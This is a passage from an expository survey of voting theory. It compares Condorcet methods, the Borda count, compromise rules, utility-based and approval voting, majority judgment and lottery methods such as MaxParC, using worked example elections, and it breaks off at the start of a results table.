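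A rule can count places and still satisfy the Condorcet criterion. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) examines rules that eliminate candidates with low Borda totals, recount the points among those who remain and repeat. A Condorcet winner gets more than half of the votes in every head-to-head contest and so always has an above-average total, which means that a rule that removes only below-average candidates will never remove the Condorcet winner. In the four-way version of Election 2, B's 47-point lead over A depends on the presence of C and D. Both fall below the average of 150 and are eliminated, and A then beats B by 51 to 49.

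### More points for second place

Supporters of B could change the points instead of the list. With three candidates, first place could earn 1 point, second place *s* and last place 0. In Election 2, A would get 51 points, C 49 and B 100*s*, so B would win if *s* were above 0.51. The Borda count sets *s* at 0.5, so B narrowly loses. A candidate whom every voter ranks second beats a majority favourite when *s* exceeds the favourite's share of first choices.

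The drawback is that any value of *s* other than 0.5 will sometimes elect a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura cite estimates that, with 101 voters and a Condorcet loser among the candidates, that candidate wins 0.1 per cent of the time at *s* = 0.6, 1.4 per cent at 0.8 and 4.5 per cent at 1. They also prove that, for any two different values other than 0.5, each elects the Condorcet loser in some election where the other does not. Moving *s* closer to 0.5 without reaching it therefore avoids the problem in some elections but creates it in others.

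Their proof uses elections of the following kind:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | Y > X > Z |
| 10 | Z > X > Y |
| 1 | Y > Z > X |

X loses to both Y and Z by 11 to 10, so X is the Condorcet loser. But if first place earns one point and second place earns *s* = 0.6, X wins with 12 points to Y's 11 and Z's 10.6. This is a failure if the standard is avoiding Condorcet losers, but 20 of the 21 voters rank X second, and someone who values compromise might be pleased with the result. If so, it is not much of a recommendation that the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser.

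That record also prevents the Borda count from electing D in Election 3, where D gets only 99 points, against 198 for A, 165 for B and 132 for C.

The anti-plurality rule does elect D. It gives one point for every place except the last, which corresponds to *s* = 1 in a three-candidate race, so D gets 99 points in Election 3 and the others get 66 each. It also elects B in Election 2. The rule avoids electing anyone's last choice where possible, but it treats a voter's first and third choices out of four as equally good.

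### Rules designed for compromise

Other rules look for a compromise by working down the ballots until a candidate has enough support. Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver (2018) explain in *Compromise Rules Revisited* that counting lower places gives each candidate more supporters, but the added supporters like the candidate less.

The majoritarian compromise, which the economist Murat Sertel proposed in 1986, counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until a candidate has a majority. If several candidates reach a majority at the same step, the one with the most support wins. In Election 1 nobody has a majority of first choices. Adding second choices gives Purple 100 supporters, Red 70 and Blue 30, so Purple wins. In Elections 2 and 3, A wins with a majority of first choices. Compromise therefore plays a role only when no candidate has a first-choice majority.

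*Fallback Bargaining*, by Brams and Kilgour, describes a procedure that counts first-place supporters, then adds lower places one at a time until a candidate has every voter's support. In Election 2, A has 51 first-place supporters and C has 49, but B wins when second places are added because all 100 voters rank B second. In Election 3, A, B and C each have 66 supporters within the top two places and D has none, but D wins when third places are added because all 99 voters rank D third. Every voter also makes the same sacrifice, since the winner is one place below their favourite in Election 2 and two places below in Election 3.

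Requiring unanimity gives very small groups a lot of power. *A Characterization of the Maxmin Rule in the Context of Voting* examines a rule equivalent to fallback bargaining and shows that adding a voter changes nothing if someone has already submitted the same ranking. If one voter ranks C > B > A, fallback bargaining therefore elects B whether one other voter or 99 rank A > B > C. It also produces a tie among all the candidates when each is somebody's last choice, because no candidate has unanimous support until last places are counted, and then they all do. This is almost certain in an election with thousands of voters.

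A quota between a majority and unanimity avoids the worst of this, but the choice of quota can decide the winner. In Election 2, A wins with any quota up to 51 voters, and B wins with any quota of 52 or more. In Election 3, the winner changes from A to D when the quota rises from 66 to 67.

*A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026) offers one way to compare quotas. Voters and candidates occupy points in a space, and each voter prefers nearer candidates. A rule is judged by the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the smallest total for any candidate. This ratio never exceeds 5 under the majoritarian compromise, or about 4.24 with a quota of about 38 per cent. Under unanimity it has no fixed limit. If 99 voters stand where A stands, one stands with C, and B is halfway between, unanimity elects B, whose total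 distance is 50 times as large as A's. Total distance is only one standard, but it gives little support for requiring everyone's agreement.

These compromise rules can disagree with the Condorcet criterion and the Borda count at once. Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver construct an election with 100 voters and six candidates in which candidate *c* beats every rival head-to-head and also has the highest Borda total. No quota elects *c*:

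| Places counted | Support for *c* | Highest support |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 18 | *a*, 19 |
| Top two | 35 | *b*, 36 |
| Top three | 52 | *d*, 53 |
| Top four | 68 | *e*, 69 |
| Top five | 90 | *f*, 100 |

A different candidate narrowly beats *c* at each step. The figures for *c* add up to 263, its Borda total, because a voter's first choice is counted at all five steps, the second choice at four, and so on. The Borda count thus adds up support at every step, while a compromise rule elects whoever leads at the step where it stops. This makes the Borda count a better measure of broad support when there is no particular reason to prefer one cut-off over another. But if being someone's last choice is uniquely bad, there is a reason to stop at the step that excludes only last place, and *f*, whom nobody ranks last, is the natural winner.

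### Do head-to-head counts throw information away?

Saari's argument for counting places is broader than the one about compromise candidates. He claims that head-to-head comparisons discard information that any sensible rule should use, and compares them to departments that each hold part of a file and never share it. In one example, 30 voters rank six candidates: Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine and Fred. Ten voters rank them in that alphabetical order. Another ten use the same order but move Ann to the bottom. The last ten move both Ann and Barb to the bottom, with Barb last.

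Suppose the group first votes between Deanna and Elaine, and each winner then faces the next candidate in the order Connie, Barb, Ann, Fred. Fred wins the last vote by 20 to 10, although all 30 voters prefer Connie, Deanna and Elaine to him. The Borda count elects Connie with 120 points and puts Fred last with 30.

The example is a good warning against deciding things through a series of two-way votes, but it is not much of an argument against the Condorcet criterion. Ann beats Barb, Barb beats Connie and Connie beats Ann, so there is no Condorcet winner, and no standard Condorcet method would elect Fred. Much of Saari's other evidence shows that the Borda count allows fewer paradoxes than any other scoring rule, but not that it is better than a Condorcet method.

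Saari's more technical argument is that certain groups of voters should cancel out. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as A > B > C and C > B > A, clearly should. Saari thinks three voters who rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B should too, because each candidate comes first once, second once and third once. According to an article by Dana Mackenzie quoted in *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, a critical page on a range-voting site, everyone Saari asked agreed that such a trio should produce a tie.

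Trios of this kind can change the Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank B > A > C and two rank A > B > C. B beats A by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner. Adding two of Saari's trios gives A four more votes against B and B two more against A, so A wins that contest by 6 to 5. A also beats C by 7 to 4 and becomes the Condorcet winner. The Borda count still elects B, by 14 points to A's 13, because each trio adds three points to every candidate's total.

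Saari's explanation is that the trio produces the same pairwise totals as a group containing an irrational voter. In the trio, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. The totals are the same for two voters with opposite rankings plus a third who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Head-to-head counting therefore treats rational voters as though some had circular preferences.

Risse replies that the trio cancels out only if one already thinks places are what matter. Removing it eliminates two votes for A over B but only one for B over A, so it is not neutral for anyone who thinks pairwise comparisons matter. Both sides accept removing a pair of opposite rankings because that is neutral on both views. Risse also dismisses the concern about irrational voters. When people submit rankings, everyone can see that no one's preferences are circular, and Risse argues that if some were, the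 Borda count could not apply.

Risse defends a version of majority rule but thinks the Borda count is also reasonable, and so does not conclude that Condorcet was right. This version of majority rule selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, while the Borda count selects the candidate with the most support across all rankings. Supporters of each method can claim that it maximises something worthwhile, and can cite a version of Condorcet's jury theorem in its favour. For Borda, this is Young's result for voters who are barely better than chance. Risse therefore thinks neither side can refute the other by listing results that only the other method's opponents find odd.

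Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, answers that the Borda count can handle circular preferences. A Borda total is the sum of a candidate's pairwise votes, so it can be calculated without rankings, and a voter with circular preferences adds the same amount to every candidate. Saari also complains that Risse's idea of a "reasonable" rule has little substance. Risse had welcomed an argument that the results of many rules are acceptable because approval voting could produce them from sincere ballots. Saari points out that approval voting can produce almost any result from sincere ballots, perhaps even the election of a Condorcet loser.

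Saari is right on both points, but the first weakens the larger case. If pairwise totals are enough to calculate the Borda count, they contain all the information it uses. The Condorcet criterion ignores the size of each win. In the four-way version of Election 2, A gets 51 votes in each contest, for a total of 153. B gets 49 against A, 51 against C and 100 against D, for a total of 200. The dispute is over whether B's much larger win over D should count in a choice between B and A. Risse seems right that no neutral principle settles this, though the case where D resembles C and its presence makes C win is a good reason to be wary of counting it.

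In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan try to settle the matter by measuring what each rule sacrifices. When majority rule and the Borda count rank two candidates differently, Nitzan and Nitzan take the rejected candidate's lead under the other rule and divide it by that candidate's total under that rule. In the four-way version of Election 2, choosing A sacrifices a lead of 47 out of B's 200 points, or 23.5 per cent. Choosing B sacrifices a lead of 2 out of A's 51 votes, or about 4 per cent. The Borda count sacrifices less here, but they find that majority rule sacrifices less on average. Their method gives the two principles equal weight, which is the point in dispute. It also ranks plurality above majority rule, which few people on either side would accept, since plurality can elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate head-to-head.

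Saari's complaint about lost information also applies to the Borda count, since no ranking shows how much the 51 voters in Election 2 would lose by accepting B.

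## The case for counting how strongly voters feel

Suppose each voter in Election 2 gives 1 to their first choice, 0 to their last and *u*, a number in between, to their second. Economists call these numbers utilities, and their sum across voters is the usual measure of total welfare. A's total is 51, because 51 voters rank A first and the rest rank A last. C's total is 49. All 100 voters rank B second, so B's total is 100*u*, which is higher than A's exactly when *u* is greater than 0.51. More generally, everyone's second choice has a higher total than a majority's favourite when *u* is greater than the favourite's share of the vote.

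The arithmetic is the same as for a scoring rule that gives *s* points for second place, but the rule's designer fixes *s* before any election, whereas *u* describes these particular voters. If *u* is 0.9 and B is elected instead of A, A's 51 supporters lose 0.1 each, or 5.1 in all, and the other 49 voters gain 0.9 each, or 44.1 in all. If *u* is 0.3, the supporters lose 35.7 and the others gain only 14.7, so A is the better choice. On this view, a strong preference of 51 voters should prevail, but a slight one should not override a strong preference of the other 49.

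Counting utilities doesn't always favour the compromise candidate. In Election 1, Purple's total is 25 + 75*u* and Red's is 45 + 25*u*, so Purple is ahead only if *u* is above 0.4. If voters care little about any candidate except their favourite, Red has the higher total.

Election 3 also needs a value for third place. Suppose voters value their four choices at 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, and would approve of their top three:

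| Candidate | Total utility | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 66 |
| B | 64.35 | 66 |
| C | 62.7 | 66 |
| D | 89.1 | 99 |

D loses to each rival by 66 to 33, but in each contest the 66 voters who prefer the rival would give up at most 0.1 each by accepting D, while the other 33 would gain 0.9 each. D keeps the highest total as long as third place is worth more than two-thirds. This is the clearest case for electing a candidate who beats no one, and it can be made only with a method that uses more than the order in which voters rank the candidates.

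### Dahl's problem of intensity

Majority rule counts how many people prefer an option but ignores how strongly they prefer it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic statement of this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), where he asked whether majority rule still makes sense when a minority feels much more passionately than the majority. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, summarise Dahl's pessimistic answer that no constitutional provision could realistically help, because intensity is hard to observe and it is hard to decide when a minority's feelings are strong enough to prevail.

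They test a possible way round this, which is to give voters a limited amount of extra weight and let them choose where to use it. In 2016 they asked 647 Californians about four ballot propositions. Some respondents got one bonus vote to add to any proposition. Others could cast fewer but heavier votes, in a simplified form of quadratic voting, a system in which each extra unit of influence on an issue uses up more voting credits than the last. Everyone also divided 100 points among the propositions by importance, which gave a measure of welfare.

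Both systems produced the same four results as ordinary majority voting. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez redrew voters from their samples 10,000 times. In the bonus-vote sample, majority voting achieved 71 per cent of the possible improvement over random decisions, and bonus votes achieved 85 per cent. In the quadratic sample, majority voting achieved 94 per cent and quadratic voting 98 per cent. These differences in averages were not statistically significant. When a minority won, total welfare fell in 11 per cent of the bonus-vote simulations and 31 per cent of the quadratic ones.

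So the gains look modest, at least on issues where majority voting already does well. The method also requires several decisions together. In an election for a single office, voters have no other issue to save their votes for.

### Asking which candidates are acceptable

Approval voting is a simpler proposal. *Is the Condorcet Winner the True Compromise?*, an essay that supports it, gives the example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Two of them rank Pizza Palace first, Veg n' Go second and Burger Barn third. The third friend is vegan and ranks Veg n' Go first, Burger Barn second and Pizza Palace last, because it has nothing for vegans. Pizza Palace is the first choice of a majority. But if the two pizza lovers think Veg n' Go is 99 per cent as good, all three friends would approve of Veg n' Go, and only two would approve of Pizza Palace.

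The essay's author would still accept Veg n' Go if it were only 40 per cent as good, even though that choice would give less total welfare. If each friend's favourite is worth 1 and the vegan gets nothing from Pizza Palace, Veg n' Go totals 1.8 and Pizza Palace 2. Someone who picks Veg n' Go anyway must think that avoiding an unacceptable result for one person matters more than the total.

Approval voting can also fail to elect the candidate with the highest total utility, because a ballot records only whether each candidate is above or below the voter's own cutoff. If *u* is 0.4 in Election 2 and everyone approves of B, B gets 100 approvals even though B's total utility is 40 and A's is 51. If *u* is 0.9 but A's supporters approve only of A, B gets at most 49 approvals and loses. If all of C's supporters approve of B, B wins when three of A's supporters do too, so the result may depend on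 where a few voters set their cutoffs.

The essay also claims that approval voting gives its winner legitimacy because the winner beats every rival head-to-head on the approval ballots. The winner does beat every rival on those ballots, but only because a voter who approves of both A and B counts as indifferent between them. The essay even counts it as an advantage that nobody would learn of a different Condorcet winner. That is a weak defence against the majoritarian complaint, since 51 voters would still prefer A even if their ballots didn't record it.

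The essay's real example is the 1985 election of The Institute of Management Sciences, a professional society. Members received an experimental ballot for approvals and rankings along with the official plurality ballot. In one contest, B beat C by 1,038 approvals to 908, but supposedly 901 voters preferred C to B and 900 preferred B to C.

The original report, Fishburn and Little's *An Experiment in Approval Voting* (1986), does not identify C as the Condorcet winner. C won the official vote with 835 votes to B's 827 and A's 166. To estimate the contest between B and C, Fishburn and Little added the preferences of A's voters, of whom 73 favoured B and 66 favoured C. This gave B 900 votes and C 901. A's other 27 voters had expressed no preference between B and C. If they had split in the same proportion, B would have led by 914.2 to 913.8. Fishburn and Little called the contest too close to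 decide.

The election therefore can't show that approval voting overruled a Condorcet winner, but it does show that two candidates can be almost level head-to-head and still differ in how widely voters accept them. Of C's voters, 43 per cent also approved of B, while only 27 per cent of B's voters approved of C. In a contest for two posts at the same election, the five candidates finished in the same order by approvals as they did head-to-head.

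### Can majority rule err between two candidates?

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who devised majority judgment, reject the majoritarian argument at its starting point. In their view majority rule can choose wrongly even between two candidates, and so Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, call it "a good property" of both methods that they can fail the Condorcet criterion. Their reason is what they call the domination paradox, which three voters are enough to produce:

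| Voter | Grade for X | Grade for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Very good |
| 2 | Fair | Good |
| 3 | Excellent | Fair |

Y wins by two votes to one. But X's grades are Excellent, Good and Fair, while Y's are Very good, Good and Fair. X's best grade is higher and the other two are the same. If the grades mean the same thing to everyone, and it makes no difference which voter gave which grade, X should win.

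Balinski and Laraki apply this to a poll from the French presidential election of 2012. François Hollande's grades were better overall than Nicolas Sarkozy's in this sense, but the same grades could have come from a group of voters in which about 60 per cent preferred Sarkozy and 26 per cent preferred Hollande. In fact, most respondents with a preference chose Hollande, so the example shows only that majority rule could have gone wrong.

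The argument seriously challenges May's theorem as a defence of majority rule, because it still treats voters equally and candidates equally and changes only what voters mark on the ballot. But it doesn't help B in Election 2. If all 51 of A's supporters grade A Excellent and B lower, A's median grade is Excellent however much the other 49 voters dislike A. B's median must be lower, because C's supporters also prefer someone else. Majority judgment therefore elects A, and on similar grades it elects A in Election 3 too.

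Balinski and Laraki would not regard this as a mistake. They call a pair of candidates polarised if no voter grades both of them higher than another voter does. They prove that majority judgment agrees with majority rule on such pairs whenever the scale has enough grades and there are no ties. A and B are such a pair if everyone gives B the same grade. Their method is meant to give mild majorities less power over passionate minorities, but a grade affects the median only through which side of it the grade falls on, so how strong the minority's dislike is makes no difference here.

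### Comparing one voter's feelings with another's

A more basic objection to adding utilities is that nobody can observe whether one person's 0.9 means as much as another's. A's supporters in Election 2 may have more at stake than A's opponents.

Suppose the gap between first and last choice matters *k* times as much to each of A's supporters as to each opponent. With *u* at 0.9, if B is elected, the supporters lose 5.1*k* and the opponents gain 44.1, so B is still better unless *k* is above about 8.6. With *u* at 0.6, the supporters lose 20.4*k* and the opponents gain 29.4, so a *k* of 1.5 reverses the result. A rough comparison is enough when the difference in feeling is large, but many real disagreements may be closer to the second case.

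*Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that comparing utilities is a political decision, which modern democracies have already made by adopting one person, one vote. If everyone counts equally, each voter's utilities should go on the same scale before anyone adds them up. Casella and Sanchez did something similar by giving every respondent the same 100 points, and Elections 2 and 3 use a common scale by giving each voter's first choice a value of 1 and last choice a value of 0.

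This is a reasonable idea of equality, but it again lets a losing candidate change the winner. Suppose *u* is 0.9 and C withdraws from Election 2. For A's supporters, B is now the worst candidate and drops from 0.9 to 0. For the other 49 voters, B is now the best and rises from 0.9 to 1. A then beats B by 51 to 49, although B led A by 90 to 51 when C was running. Without rescaling, B would win both times, but voters with larger utilities would have more influence, so supporters of counting intensity have to accept one problem or the other.

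We may be able to use less demanding information. Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, assumes only that people can say whether they prefer one option to a second by more than they prefer a third to a fourth, and then compares these judgements across people by rank. In Election 2, A's supporters could say whether they consider B closer to A or to C. Their answers would show whether *u* is above or below one half, which nearly settles the matter when A's share is 51 per cent but would tell us much less if it were 80 per cent.

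### Overruling 98 voters out of 99

Even accurate comparisons of how strongly voters feel may not justify overruling a majority. Darlington considers it the essence of majority rule that a voter who loves A and loathes B helps A no more than one who slightly prefers A. Without that guarantee, a candidate can lose even when 98 of 99 voters prefer them to the winner, as the two examples show.

Accepting the score voting result is coherent if the ratings are accurate, although voters have an obvious reason to exaggerate them. One can also care about intensity without accepting that result. For B to have the higher total in Election 2, A's opponents need to feel only about 4 per cent more strongly than A's supporters about the choice between A and B. For D to have a higher total than A in Election 3, the minority must feel more than twice as strongly as the majority. In Darlington's example,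 the lone voter must feel more than 98 times as strongly as each of the others. A voting rule could limit the weight of any one voter's feelings, and so accept the first two results but not the third.

The majority judgment result has no such defence. If the six grades are treated as points, A totals 395 and B, the winner, totals 298, so B has less support by total as well as by majority. Darlington reports that Balinski and Laraki reply that such cases are artificial and would seldom occur, but thinks they would become more common if some voters mainly used the top of the scale and others the bottom.

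Balinski and Laraki also argue that approval voting can fail just as badly. In their example, eight of nine voters prefer Y to X, but four of them think well of both candidates and four think poorly of both. The ninth thinks X is slightly above average and Y slightly below. If voters approve of everyone above average, X wins by five approvals to four. Darlington replies that voters in a two-candidate race would know that approving both or neither has no effect, so they would approve only the one they prefer, and approval voting would amount to majority rule. This is convincing for two candidates, but it also means that approval voting would elect A over B if C withdrew from Election 2.

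### When majorities and totals agree

In all these examples, the majority's favourite differs from the candidate with the highest total. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, asks when the two coincide. For any two candidates, each voter has a utility difference, which is their utility for the first minus their utility for the second. A majority prefers the first candidate if the median of these differences is positive, and the first candidate has the higher total if their mean is positive. If the mean and the median have the same sign for every pair, a Condorcet winner exists and also has the highest total utility.

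One sufficient condition is that the mean difference for each pair is larger than the standard deviation of the differences, because the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. Pivato also shows that agreement becomes almost certain in large electorates if voters' utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution, or from any other distribution whose mean and median differences have the same sign. With seven candidates, 10,000 voters and some illustrative constants, the probability of agreement is at least 97.5 per cent. Similar results hold when voters prefer candidates who are closer to them on the issues, provided that opinion is spread symmetrically around a centre and voters' dissatisfaction grows at least in proportion to distance.

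Election 2 fails the condition when *u* is 0.9. The difference between A and B is +0.1 for 51 voters and −0.9 for 49, so the median is +0.1 and the mean is −0.39. Drawing millions of voters from a population divided in the same way would only make it more certain that the median and mean have opposite signs. Pivato's theorems give good grounds for trusting Condorcet methods when opinion is roughly symmetrical, but the dispute over polarising winners concerns electorates where it isn't.

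Majorities and totals also agree if all preferences are equally strong. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings (2026)* gives a short proof for voters who assign every option a utility of either 1 or 0. If an option loses no head-to-head contest, no other option has more approvals, so none has a higher total. Majorities and totals can disagree only if some voters give an option a utility between 0 and 1, as everyone does for B.

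### How much welfare do Condorcet methods lose?

Simulations can estimate how much this matters across many elections. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) compared voting rules by how often they elected the Condorcet winner and, separately, by how much utility their winners provided. In *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, Merrill and Tideman (1991) replaced invented utilities with candidate ratings from surveys of American presidential elections between 1972 and 1984. Approval voting and a Condorcet method chose candidates with remarkably similar average utility, and plurality did significantly worse.

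Scoring rules can also come close to maximising welfare. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2006), in *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, studied three candidates whose utilities were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With two voters, the Borda count chose the candidate with the highest total utility 74 per cent of the time, and plurality did so 64 per cent of the time. In larger groups, the best scoring rules for total welfare were generally close to the Borda count. If the aim was to help the worst-off voter, the best rules were close to anti-plurality, the rule that elects D in Election 3.

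*A voting theory primer for rationalists* describes a measure that gives 100 per cent to the candidate with the highest total and, on average, 0 to a randomly chosen candidate. In early work by the mathematician Warren Smith, score voting was almost always at or near the top. The primer's author later used more realistic assumptions about voters and found that other methods could do better because strategic voting harmed them less.

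*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) places voters and candidates on a two-dimensional map of political opinion. The Condorcet method, score voting and the Borda count elected equally central candidates in three scenarios without sharp polarisation. In another scenario, 55 per cent of voters clustered on one side and 45 per cent on the other, with a candidate in between. Plurality and instant-runoff voting elected the larger group's candidate, who was 0.232 from the centre of opinion, compared with 0.028 for the winner under the best standard rule. Approval voting also failed to elect the centrist, because enough voters approved of the larger group's candidates. This result counts against expecting approval voting to find a compromise in a divided electorate. But Mukherjee measures closeness to the centre, which is not quite the same as total welfare, and assumes a particular rule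 for which candidates voters approve of.

Averages can also hide very bad individual results. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, measure the worst case by dividing the highest total utility any candidate could provide by the winner's total. In the standard model, where each voter's utilities add up to 1, this ratio has no upper limit under either the Borda count or Copeland's rule, a Condorcet method that elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. For example, suppose all voters share a second choice but care almost entirely about their favourites. If no favourite has a majority, the shared second choice is the Condorcet winner, even though its total utility is close to zero.

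Alipour and Goyal find a much better result if voters sometimes rank two candidates in the wrong order, and do so more often when the candidates are close in utility. In their model, a voter whose utilities for two candidates differ by *d* ranks them correctly with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)), so a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. In large electorates, the ratio for both rules is then at most *β*(1 + *e*^(−*β*))/(1 − *e*^(−*β*)), however many candidates there are. If *β* is 5, the best candidate's total is at most about five times the winner's.

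Mistakes help because they let intensity affect the head-to-head count. In Election 2, with *u* at 0.9 and *β* at 5, A's supporters put A above B only 62 per cent of the time, while A's opponents put B above A 99 per cent of the time. B then beats A by about 68 to 32 and C by a similar margin, so B becomes the Condorcet winner. In Election 3, with the utilities given earlier, D beats A by about 58 to 41 and also beats B and C.

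This point favours Condorcet methods, but it depends on weak preferences being unreliable. Many people know which party they slightly prefer and would rank its candidate first every time. If A's supporters are like that, they will cast the same ballots whether they would barely mind B winning or could hardly bear it, and A will win.

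## The case for sharing power through lotteries and conditional agreement

All the rules so far give the whole decision to whoever comes out ahead. Some critics think this causes the problem in Election 2. A has only two more supporters than C, but A's supporters can win without anyone else's help, so they have no reason to settle for B. These critics would give each group of voters power in proportion to its size. Because a single office can't be divided, they propose various lotteries that divide the chance of filling it.

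### Minorities that always lose

In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, the American legal scholar Lani Guinier explains why winner-takes-all elections usually seem fair. A majority may lose supporters and later become the minority, so it has a reason to treat its opponents decently. That reason disappears if the same people win every time.

Eisenberg (2017) quotes Guinier's account of Southern states that responded to the Voting Rights Act of 1965 by replacing neighbourhood districts with elections across a whole jurisdiction. Black citizens could then vote and stand for office but could not win. In a talk on the Ann Arbor District Library's website, Guinier describes a poor county where black residents outnumbered white ones but were a minority of registered voters. Every countywide office there required a majority of the vote.

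Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, gives a simpler case of nine people, five of whom always vote together. The other four have equal votes but no influence. Saunders's alternative is the random ballot, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the result. Saunders calls it lottery voting, after Amar's (1984) *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, which offered it as a thought experiment for electing legislatures. Every voter has the same chance of deciding the outcome, and a candidate with 49 per cent of first choices has a 49 per cent chance of winning.

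Suppose five people disagree with three others over eight decisions. If the five always win, each of them gets their way eight times, for a total of 40, and the three never do. If the five decide five questions and the three decide the rest, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way at least three times. Saunders thinks the second result is fairer, and a random ballot would produce something like it on average. May's theorem doesn't show that majority rule is better than a random ballot, because it covers only rules without chance. The random ballot treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and an extra vote always improves a candidate's chances. A secure majority can ignore everyone else, but a random ballot gives every group a reason to keep persuading people.

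Majoritarians reply that a fair chance to win doesn't mean winning, as Boston Review's *The Tyranny of the Majority* points out in discussing Guinier. A group may keep losing because few people like what it proposes. Saunders accepts part of this, and thinks majority rule is probably better where people move in and out of the majority from one issue to the next, since a lottery would often satisfy fewer people. Amar likewise grants majority rule "singular appeal" where "true pluralism prevails". So the argument from lasting minorities applies to Election 2 only if the 49 voters who oppose A regularly lose, which we can't tell from one election's ballots.

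The random ballot also gives B no chance of winning, because no voter ranks B first. Saunders considers the objection that a lottery discourages compromise, because a group has no reason to accept half the cake when it might get all of it. He hopes that public voting and a sense of responsibility would restrain people, which seems optimistic.

### Agree on a candidate or draw a ballot

Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, have a better answer, which is to hold the lottery only if voters fail to agree. Their basic method works as follows:

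1. Each voter secretly names one candidate as a consensus option and one as a favourite, the fallback.
2. If every voter names the same consensus option, that candidate wins.
3. Otherwise, a random ballot decides, and the favourite named on it wins.

Naming a false favourite can only hurt, because the choice matters only when that voter's own ballot comes up.

In Election 2, the fallback elects A with a probability of 51 per cent and C with a probability of 49 per cent, so it is worth 0.51 to A's supporters and 0.49 to C's. If *u*, the value of a second choice, is 0.9, all 100 voters do better by naming B. If the fallback were a majority vote, A's supporters would refuse to name B, because refusing would get them 1 instead of 0.9. Heitzig and Simmons argue that this is why groups that seek consensus but vote when they fail to reach it often end up with the majority's favourite.

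A's supporters prefer B to the draw whenever *u* is above 0.51, which is also when B's total utility exceeds A's. But unlike adding up ratings, the lottery doesn't require anyone to compare one voter's feelings with another's, which is a considerable advantage. Even if A's supporters had ten times as much at stake, each would still be choosing between 0.9 for B and 0.51 for the draw on their own scale, and would still name B.

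Heitzig and Simmons prove that agreement is stable even when groups of voters can change their votes together. If some candidate is better than the draw for at least one voter and worse for none, the only voting plans that no group could gain by abandoning are those in which everyone names the same acceptable candidate or uses a shared random signal to pick one of several. The result assumes that groups can coordinate. Without coordination, voters could get stuck with the draw, because if two of them refuse to name B, no single voter can restore the agreement.

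A single voter can cause this. If one supporter of A values B at 0.3, that voter prefers the draw and can force it on the other 99. Expected total utility then falls from about 90 to 50, slightly below the 51 that A would have provided. C, the Condorcet loser, wins almost half the time.

D fares worse in Election 3 than B does in Election 2. There the fallback elects A two times in three and B otherwise. With the earlier values of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, the comparison is:

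| Voters | Value of the draw | Value of D |
|---|---|---|
| 33 A > B > D > C | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| 33 A > C > D > B | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 33 B > C > D > A | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The 33 voters in the top row like both possible winners, so they refuse D. No other candidate suits everyone either.

### When only some voters agree

Full agreement is unrealistic in a large electorate, so Heitzig and Simmons also describe a version in which each voter says how many others must support a consensus candidate before they will too. Those who join pool their shares of the winning probability on that candidate, and everyone else keeps theirs for their favourite.

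This could help D in Election 3. The 66 voters in the lower two rows could pool their two-thirds on D, which would raise their expected values from 0.67 to 0.93 and from 0.33 to 0.6. But both groups prefer C to D, and pooling on C would give them 0.97 and 0.63. C is the last choice of the remaining 33 voters, whose expected value would drop from 0.98 to 0.33. Partial agreement guarantees each group its own share of power, but it doesn't particularly favour candidates whom nobody dislikes.

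*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) develops this idea into a method called Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC). Voters rate every candidate from 0 to 100. A voter who rates B at 30 approves of B if fewer than 30 per cent of voters do not. Once the count has determined which candidates each voter approves of, someone draws one voter's ballot at random. Of the candidates that voter approves of, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

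Suppose that in Election 2 A's supporters rate B at 10 and C's supporters rate B at 60. Nobody refuses, so all 100 voters approve of B, and B wins whichever ballot is drawn. If 20 of A's supporters rate B at 0 and the other 31 rate B at 30, those 31 still approve, because only 20 per cent refuse. B then has an 80 per cent chance of winning and A has a 20 per cent chance. If the 31 rate B at only 10, they refuse too. A cautious voter can therefore offer a compromise that takes effect only if enough others do the same.

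The same paper studies the Nash Lottery, which uses ratings to set each candidate's chance of winning. It chooses the probabilities that maximize the sum of the logarithms of voters' expected ratings. Because of the logarithms, equal percentage changes in voters' expected ratings count equally. If voters rate honestly and *u* is 0.9, the Nash Lottery elects B with certainty in Election 2.

The Nash Lottery also elects D with certainty in Election 3. Moving one percentage point of probability from D to A would raise 66 voters' expected ratings by about 0.1 per cent each and lower the other 33 voters' by 1 per cent each, so the losses outweigh the gains. The same is true of moving it to B or C. The method can therefore elect a candidate who beats no one, and it does so without comparing voters' feelings on a common scale, although the 33 voters who prefer the random ballot would object. Heitzig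 and Simmons favour MaxParC because it relies less on chance and is easier to count. Under the Nash Lottery, raising one candidate's rating can also improve another's chances.

They compared these methods with eight others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to strategic. Satisfaction is 0 for a voter's last choice and 100 per cent for their favourite:

| Methods | Average satisfaction |
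|---|---|
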